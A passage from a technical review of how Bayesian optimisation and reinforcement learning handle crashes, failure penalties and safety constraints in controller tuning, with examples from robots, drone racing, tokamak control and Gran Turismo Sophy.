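Because of the H terms, the updated model is no longer exactly a Gaussian process, so Marco and colleagues approximate it with one. They estimate c as the value that best explains the recorded successes and crashes, combined with a broad prior on c. Without the prior, the estimate would go to minus infinity if every trial crashed and to plus infinity if every trial succeeded.

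They tested the model on Apollo, stopping a trial if the hand moved 13 cm from its starting position or accelerated at 3 m/s². In two of the searches, the learner received only a signal that a trial had failed. In the other, it also recorded how far the hand had moved in trials that stayed within the distance limit, and used a second model to learn that limit.

| Search | Trials | Failed trials | Cost of final controller |
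|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters, failure signal only | 30 | 17 | 0.75 |
| Two parameters, separate model of hand movement | 30 | 7 to 14 | 0.41 |
| Five parameters, failure signal only | 80 | 65 | 0.34 |

In the second search, seven evaluations failed in each of the two models, and the same trial may have failed in both. The learner estimated the distance limit at 12.75 cm, close to the true 13 cm.

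In the five-parameter search, the first 51 trials all failed, so they showed only which parameters to avoid. After the first success, half of the remaining 28 trials succeeded. One of them, trial 69, barely kept the pole up and had a cost of 51.64, about 90 times that of the first success. The estimated threshold jumped from about 0.6 to 51.52, and the search continued. With a fixed crash penalty of 5, this controller's cost would have been about ten times that of a crash.

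The episode shows that the model can handle the problem that had forced a restart in 2016. But the team ran no search with a fixed penalty for comparison, so the episode is not evidence that the model finds better controllers than a search with a well-chosen penalty would. The team had also changed the cost weights since 2016, so the costs in the two tables are not comparable.

### Learning what causes the crash

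The second Apollo search used information that a single cost leaves out. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) bases its main method on such information. One Gaussian process predicts the cost, using only successful trials. Another predicts the quantity that causes crashes and learns the limit on it by the threshold method. To choose the next trial, the learner multiplies the expected improvement by the probability of avoiding a crash, so an expected improvement of 0.2 with a 50% chance of crashing counts as 0.1.

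Researchers used the method to tune four gains on Solo, a light four-legged robot, so that it would jump as high as possible. Higher jumps need more electric current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut the motors down and the robot lands badly. The learner received the sum of the peak motor currents after each successful jump, but no measurement after a failed one.

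In 50 trials, the learner found a jump that raised the robot's body to 0.78 m, from 0.25 m at rest. Manual tuning in earlier work had reached 0.65 m. The robot failed ten times in one region of high gains, and the best jump, at trial 26, came from close to that region. Ten repetitions of this jump drew about 104 amperes on average. The team had not known the current limit beforehand, and the learner estimated it at about 112 amperes. A cautious guess of 100 amperes would have excluded the best controller.

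In simulation, Marco and colleagues compared this method with three ways of penalising crashes. The high penalty was an upper bound on the cost, the middle one was the cost of the first trial, and the adaptive one was the worst cost so far. They used mathematical test functions with 2, 6 and 10 parameters, each with several separate safe regions, and ran each 100-trial search 100 times. The table gives the average number of failures per search.

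| Method | 2 parameters | 6 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High penalty | 30 | 35 | 47 |
| Middle penalty | 30 | 36 | 50 |
| Adaptive penalty | 31 | 36 | 49 |
| Separate crash model, limit learned | 21 | 31 | 22 |
| SafeOpt, limit known | 0 | not run | not run |

The size of the penalty hardly affected the number of failures, while the separate crash model reduced them and led to lower costs. But none of the penalties was enormous compared with the ordinary costs, so the result does not contradict the distortion in the pole example. Unlike a penalty, the crash model requires the engineer to know which quantity causes the crashes and to be able to measure it when a trial succeeds.

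### Penalties that adjust to the model

Stenger and Abel propose a simpler remedy that needs no second kind of model. The program first fits a Gaussian process to the successful trials alone. It assigns each crashed controller an artificial cost three standard deviations above the model's prediction, within limits that depend on the costs of the successful trials. It recalculates these artificial costs after every trial. They are high enough to steer the search away from the crashed controllers, but not so high that the model has to fit a huge jump.

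They compared this with existing treatments, such as assigning a fixed cost or using the data from before the crash, on ten simulated tuning problems. The table shows median scores for the same optimiser with the two treatments. A score of 0 means the search matched the best known controller, and 1 means it did only as well as random search.

| Problem | Settings that crash | Existing treatment | Adjusted penalty |
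|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing robot, two parameters | 45% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Inverted pendulum, two parameters | 20% | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Self-driving car | 7% | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Underwater vehicle guidance | 52% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Milling tool | 0% | 0.40 | 1.02 |

The milling tool never crashed, so crashes cannot explain the large difference there. The results for the milling tool, the car and the underwater vehicle come from only ten runs each, so none of them is strong evidence. The first two results come from 50 runs each and are more convincing.

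An older method, pattern search, did even better on those two problems, with scores of 0.01 and 0.00. It tries steps in set directions from the best controller so far and moves only if a step lowers the cost. Because it fits no model, a crash cannot distort predictions about other controllers. It could even handle an infinite cost, since it only compares each cost with the best so far. It did not keep its advantage on all the problems with more parameters.

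von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints*, combined the adjusted penalty with a local search. The learner starts from a working controller, uses a few nearby trials to estimate the slope of the cost, and takes a step downhill. If the new controller crashes, the learner returns to one that worked. The artificial cost of a crash is

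max( predicted cost at the crash, predicted cost of the current controller ) + 3 × standard deviation at the crash

For the crash at 0.1 in the pole example, with 0.6 as the current gain, this gives 2.13 + 3 × 0.76, or about 4.4. The model then predicts a cost of 1.8 at 0.8, again close to the true 1.95.

They tested the method on a laboratory system of connected water tanks, in which a pump and valves control the levels. A trial crashed if the water in any tank reached a set limit. With two parameters to tune and a limit of 7.5 litres, the learner reduced the tracking error by about 33% in 33 trials without a crash. With a limit of 6.1 litres, three trials crashed and the learner reached a similar result. With five parameters, starting from poor but working settings, it reduced the error by about 50% in 54 trials, again without a crash.

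These counts are far lower than Apollo's 65 failures in 80 trials, but water tanks are easier to keep within limits than a pole is to keep upright, and the Apollo searches began from a random controller. Local search can stop at a controller that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The team compared it only with random search and only in simulation, where it needed more trials on the easy two-parameter problems but found much better controllers on the harder ones.

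### A budget of failures

A penalty expresses the harm of a crash in the same units as ordinary performance. Some engineers may find it easier to say how many crashes they can afford. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, designed a learner that takes this number as an input. Before each trial it sets a required probability of success, ρ, which depends on how many failures B and trials T remain. It updates ρ through z, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ρ:

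new z = z + F × (2.33 - z)/B - (2.33 + z) × B/(2T)

F is 1 if the last trial failed and 0 otherwise. The value 2.33 corresponds to a 99% probability of success. Suppose ρ is 50% and 50 trials remain. If five failures remain in the budget, a success lowers ρ to 45%, so the learner can take slightly more risk. If the last trial failed and five failures remain, ρ rises to 64%, and if only one remains, it rises to 99%. The learner can jump to unexplored regions when ρ is 50% or below, but above 50% it considers only controllers that meet the requirement.

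On a test function with six parameters and a budget of 10 failures in 100 trials, the learner averaged 90 successful trials and ended 0.09 above the best possible cost. Two methods that ignored the budget averaged 68 and 61 successful trials and ended 0.33 and 0.14 above the best possible cost. They missed some of their trials because the experiment stopped them once they had used up the 10 allowed failures.

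Marco and colleagues also tuned four gains on a simulated cart and pole, allowing at most 15 failures in 100 trials. Over ten repetitions, their method found better controllers than the same two rival methods did. They chose this simulation to represent experiments in which a person has to reset the platform after each crash.

### Trying not to fail at all

If a single crash could destroy the machine, tuning must avoid crashes altogether. SafeOpt, which Berkenkamp and colleagues applied to a quadrotor in 2016, starts from a controller known to be safe. It tries another only if its model predicts with high confidence that the new one will stay within a known safety limit. Each success reduces the model's uncertainty about similar controllers, so SafeOpt can gradually try more of them.

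Suppose that costs above 5 are unsafe for the pole, and that the first trial, at a gain of 1.2, has a cost of 2.44. Let the model have a prior mean of 2.44 and a prior standard deviation of 3. If the learner only tries gains whose predicted cost plus two standard deviations is below 5, then with ℓ = 0.5 it can next try gains between about 0.98 and 1.42. All of these gains are actually safe, but the learner needs several such steps to reach 0.8.

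The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. With a length scale of 2, the same calculation would permit gains up to about 2.1, where the true cost is around 28 and the pole is almost unstable. The learner could not detect from a single trial that the length scale is wrong. Marco and colleagues point out that a related method, which also expands a safe region from a stable start, still had failures on a real robot.

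A cautious method can also miss the best controller. In the simulated comparison, SafeOpt had no failures on the two-parameter function, but it never left the safe region where it started, so it missed better controllers in other regions. This would not matter for the pole, whose stabilising gains form a single range. SafeOpt was also too slow to run with six or ten parameters.

### What a few dozen trials can establish

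The hardware experiments show that Bayesian optimisation can improve a real controller in one to three hours, even when some trials crash. They also include one clear case of a real danger, in which a stable controller scored worse than a penalty that had looked reasonable beforehand.

The experiments on real machines are too small to establish which treatment of crashes is best. Most studies report a single search for each setting, and the result of one search depends on the starting controller, the noise and the order of the trials. The machines, limits and cost functions also differ from study to study. To compare two treatments, a team would have to run many searches with each on the same machine, so the direct comparisons come from simulation.

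A few successful runs also do not show that the final controller is reliable. Apollo completed five test runs with each final controller in 2016, but a controller that failed in 45% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing all five. A controller that failed in about 26% of jumps would have the same chance of completing ten. The water-tank learner's 54 trials without a crash cannot be used to estimate the crash rate on other machines, because the learner was designed to stay close to controllers that had worked.

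Reported trial counts can also leave out some of the work. The 2016 team ran a few experiments beforehand to set up the Gaussian process. In the 2019 experiments, a backup controller took over when a new one became unstable, so a person had to intervene less often. Some controllers were still too aggressive for the backup to keep the pole from falling. Von Rohr and colleagues assume that the machine can detect a crash and return to its starting state, and note that full automation may require such a backup.

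Stenger and colleagues see the lack of standard test problems as a major gap in the field, and have started a shared collection, TuneControl, with guidelines for baselines and statistical analysis. They also distinguish crash constraints, ordinary constraints and safe optimisation, which earlier reviews often overlooked or confused. Research on crashes is also moving beyond numerical costs. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) concerns learners that are told which of two trials was better.

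## Reports from working systems: penalties for crashes, falls and loss of control

A neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers needs more than a few dozen trials, so engineers usually train it on a very large number of simulated trials and then move the finished controller to the machine. The teams that have done this publish their reward functions, which show the failure penalties used in working systems. These papers are weaker evidence on whether another penalty would have worked better, because researchers rarely publish the designs they abandoned, and only three of the five systems below come with a comparison of different ways to treat failure.

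*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flew a course of gates and won several races against each of three human champions. Two other systems control tokamaks, ring-shaped fusion research machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), a neural network sets the voltages of 19 coils in TCV, a Swiss tokamak. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a network sets the heating power and plasma shape in DIII-D, an American tokamak. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents Gran Turismo Sophy, which races cars in a PlayStation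 game. In *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), a four-legged robot called Solo-12 learns to climb stairs and other obstacles.

| System | Ordinary reward | Charge for failure | How it applied | Where training took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | progress towards the next gate, plus smaller terms | 5 | once, and the trial ended | simulator, adjusted with about 50 seconds of real flight |
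| TCV controller | up to 100 per second of accurate control | "a large negative reward" | once, and the trial ended | physics simulator |
| DIII-D controller | plasma pressure, roughly 2 | loss of that reward, plus the excess risk | whenever the predicted risk was too high | model fitted to data |
| Sophy | progress along the track, plus gains on opponents | separate charges for collisions, walls and leaving the track | at each contact, and the trial continued | the game itself |
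| Solo-12 | following the commanded speed | a share of all future reward | at each violation, and the simulation continued | physics simulator |

### Failing early to escape running costs

Ending a trial penalises a controller only if it would have earned reward by continuing. Suppose a controller receives a penalty of 1 per step, has 100 steps left, and would receive a penalty of 50 for a crash. Its total penalty would be 100 if it finished the trial and 50 if it crashed at once. A learner that minimised this total perfectly would crash as soon as it could. It would do better to continue only if fewer than 50 steps were left.

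The designer can remove the incentive to crash by raising the crash penalty above 100, or by adding 1 to the reward for every step, so that continuing carries no penalty. Applying the penalty of 1 per step after the crash as well, up to step 100, would also work. Discounting can remove the incentive too. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for 100 steps total about 63, which is still more than the crash penalty, but with 0.98 they total about 43, which is less.

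Published rewards can come close to this situation. In *Counter a Drone in a Complex Neighborhood Area by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulated drone chases another. The pursuer receives -1 for every intermediate step, +100 for catching its target and -100 for hitting an obstacle or leaving the permitted area. If it can catch its target in 60 steps, doing so scores higher than crashing. But if 150 steps remain and the only chance of a catch comes at the end, crashing at once scores higher, without discounting, whenever that chance is below one half. The incentive to crash is therefore strongest early in training, like the incentive to stand still in the maze.

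Four of the five systems in the table mostly earn reward for doing well, so a controller that fails early loses the reward it could have earned later. Sophy also earns reward for progress, and its trials continue after a collision, so it could not escape later penalties by crashing. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. They cite a result by Sun and colleagues that ending all reward at a violation produces controllers that respect the constraints, provided the lowest ordinary reward is high enough. This result agrees with the theory of the penalty threshold.

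### Swift and the price of a crash

Swift's training program subtracted 5 points and ended the trial if the drone hit a gate, hit the ground or left a set volume of space. It also rewarded the drone in proportion to how much closer it moved to the next gate. If each metre earned 1 point, the penalty would equal five metres of progress on a 75-metre lap. A crash 25 metres into a three-lap race would also forfeit about 200 points of later progress, before discounting, so most of the loss would come from ending the trial.

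Swift won 15 of the 25 real races. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower. The penalty covered gates but not opponents, which Swift could not detect, so a larger gate penalty would not have prevented collisions with opponents.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, whereas Swift always flies for the fastest expected time and may risk too much when ahead. A fixed crash penalty sets the same trade-off between speed and safety for the whole race. They also note that Swift was never trained to recover from a crash. Its training trials ended when it crashed, but human pilots could carry on if the drone still flew. The paper compares Swift with other racing methods and with simpler simulators, but not with a version of Swift trained under a different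 penalty.

### Ending trials in a simulated tokamak

The TCV controller acts 10,000 times per second. A full second of perfect control earns 100, so one step earns at most 0.01. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. If it applies at every control step, all discounted future reward is worth at most 1, so a controller gives up no more than that by ending the trial. The explicit penalty therefore has to supply nearly all of the deterrent, which may be why it was large. The calculation for Swift gave the opposite result.

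Discounting also limits how far ahead the penalty matters. A failure a tenth of a second away is 1,000 control steps away, and discounting shrinks its penalty to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. Vertical instability in a tokamak develops much faster. At the highest growth rate in the experiments, about 1,400 per second, a small displacement grows a hundredfold in about 33 steps, and a penalty that far ahead keeps about 72% of its weight.

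Trials ended when they exceeded operating limits, such as the maximum coil current. Workshop slides by Felici (2022), a member of the team, also list a plasma too far from its target and a failure of the simulator's numerical solver, which have nothing to do with damage to a machine. Degrave and colleagues used rewards and ended trials early to keep the controller away from conditions that the simulator models poorly. A failure penalty can therefore protect against simulator errors as well as instability, because the controller learns to stay where its training is likely to carry over to the real tokamak.

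A follow-up study tested how exacting the ordinary reward should be. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, halved the error at which a component of the reward fell to a tenth of its maximum, and required zero error for full marks. On a simple task, where the plasma only had to keep its starting shape, this cut the average shape error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. On a harder one, the controller had to create two special points in the magnetic field and bring them together:

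| Training on the harder task | Average error in the position of the points |
|---|---|
| Forgiving reward | 0.67 cm |
| Forgiving reward, with additional training | 0.54 cm |
| Exacting reward from the start | 1.20 cm |
| Forgiving reward first, then exacting | 0.29 cm |

Each figure is an average over five simulated training runs, and the runs that used the exacting reward from the start varied widely. With that reward, a controller that placed a point wrongly scored almost nothing and got almost no indication of how to improve. Tracey and colleagues did not vary the failure penalty, but their result suggests that designers should similarly make it more severe once the controller is competent.

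### Charging for predicted risk

At DIII-D the danger was a tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break. It can lead to a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that may damage the vessel. Higher pressure is better for fusion but tends to make tearing more likely. Seo and colleagues used a model that predicts the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead, and set the reward to

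pressure, if the predicted likelihood T is below k

k - T, otherwise

With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2, the reward is 2 at a likelihood of 0.49, -0.01 at 0.51 and -0.4 at 0.9. Nearly all of the penalty comes from losing the ordinary reward at the limit. The slope beyond the limit is small, but it still lets the learner work out which direction leads back, which a fixed penalty would not.

The team then ran controllers with three values of k on the real tokamak, one experiment each. With k = 0.5 and k = 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end, although the k = 0.7 controller let the predicted likelihood rise to about 0.7. The most cautious controller, with k = 0.2, kept the likelihood very low until the fifth second, but a large instability occurred at 5.5 seconds. The model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds ahead and the controller commanded less heating power, but the power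 was already at a preset minimum that the team had not included in training.

Seo and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs an intermediate value. One run per setting is little support for that, and the failure was specifically caused by a mismatch between training and the machine. Still, the run shows how a stricter penalty can lead to failure on real equipment. The strict controller spent more of its time near the lower limit of its heating power, so it could not reduce the power further when it needed to.

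### Collision penalties in a race

The reports on Sophy contain the most direct evidence on penalty size, although its cars are virtual. Wurman and colleagues first tried penalising collisions according to blame, but test drivers and race stewards judged the resulting controllers much too aggressive. The team then penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for hitting a car from behind.

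Removing parts of these penalties as a test made Sophy notably more aggressive, and the drivers and stewards found it much too unsportsmanlike. On Sarthe, the fastest track, raising the penalty for any collision produced "very timid agent behaviour". Adding a penalty only for collisions that were probably Sophy's fault, such as sideswiping another car on a straight, solved this. The more specific penalty worked where a larger general one had not, much as the distance to the water had helped the simulated island learner without any change in its penalty.

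A penalty can also improve ordinary performance. Over five training runs on another track, controllers trained with a penalty for leaving the course averaged 114.47 seconds per lap and stayed within bounds on 98% of laps, compared with 115.07 seconds and 90% for controllers trained without it.

Several penalties grew with the square of speed, so a second against a wall at 300 km/h was penalised nine times as heavily as one at 100 km/h. Occasional very large penalties destabilised the training of the network that estimates future reward. Wurman and colleagues limited the size of each update to that network, and on Sarthe they made the penalty for leaving the track proportional to speed instead of its square, which reduced the ratio between those two speeds from nine to three.

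No single setting suited the whole race on Sarthe. Eight cars entered the first bends together from a standing start, and human opponents made this much more chaotic than practice against copies of Sophy. The developers tried many reward functions to find a controller that started acceptably, used it for the first 2,100 metres, and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Sophy's team won the October 2021 event by 104 points to 52, but received two penalties for excessive contact on Sarthe.

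### Taking away part of the future

Constraints as Terminations replaces a fixed penalty with a chance of losing all further reward. The designer writes each constraint as a number that is positive when the robot violates it. The chance δ of termination is the largest value, over all constraints, of

p × (size of the violation) / (largest recent violation)

where the ratio cannot exceed 1 and p is the highest chance allowed for that constraint. The learning program does not draw lots. It multiplies the present reward and everything after it by 1 - δ, while the simulated robot keeps moving.

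Solo-12's torque limit is 3 newton metres. If a joint applies 3.5, the largest recent violation was 1 newton metre over the limit, and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.125. For a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted future reward is 100, and this one violation reduces it by 12.5. Violating the limit by the same amount at every step would reduce the total to about 6.5. For a robot early in training that receives 0.1 per step, one violation reduces the total by 1.25, so the penalty grows as the robot improves, without any adjustment by the designer.

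The robot had more than 60 constraint terms. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for knee or body collisions and excessive foot forces. For the others they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They compared this with stricter versions on flat ground in simulation, using four training runs each:

| Treatment of violations | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all further reward | 0 | not applicable |
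| Chance proportional to the violation, p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, which adds penalties to the learning objective | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The two strict versions learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a reward to learn from. Swift could learn even though every crash ended its trial, probably because it had only a few ways to fail and started each trial at a gate, in a state it had flown from before. The comparison with N-P3O is less decisive because Chane-Sane's team used its own version of that method. None of the versions used an ordinary fixed penalty.

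On the real robot, the controllers crossed four kinds of obstacle in 79% of 160 attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. They often would not walk sideways over stairs, and succeeded in only 42.5% of those attempts. The team also trained a version in which failing to follow the commanded speed was itself a violation, so that standing still put future reward at risk. This version succeeded in 85% of sideways stair attempts and 91% of all attempts, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

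### Cheap crashes and expensive ones

Almost all the failures in these projects happened where they did no harm. Swift's main training took 100 million simulated steps and 50 minutes on one workstation. Each trial lasted at most 1,500 steps, so there were at least about 67,000 trials, compared with 80 in the longest search on the pole-balancing robot Apollo. With so many trials, a learner can succeed even if each crash gives it little information. The penalty of 5 that worked for Swift therefore doesn't show what penalty would work for a drone that had to learn in real flight.

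Simulators also let a team train an agent repeatedly on the situations that led to its failures. Whenever Sophy lost control of a car during an evaluation, the program saved the situation from just before the loss of control and started further training from there. A driver on a real track could not safely repeat a mistake in this way.

Degrave and colleagues warn that their tokamak controllers learned to avoid disruptions in simulation but are not guaranteed to avoid them on a real machine. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate a disruption, they advise a separate protective system, such as a simpler fallback controller.

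*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025) uses reinforcement learning more cautiously, to design the plasma shutdown commands in advance against many simulated variations. It does not use reinforcement learning to control the plasma in real time. After a few initial trials, five consecutive experiments ended safely at low current and low stored energy. The researchers then raised the plasma current by about 20%, to a level for which they had no shutdown data in that type of plasma, and both attempts succeeded. They advise caution about the statistics because the sample is small.
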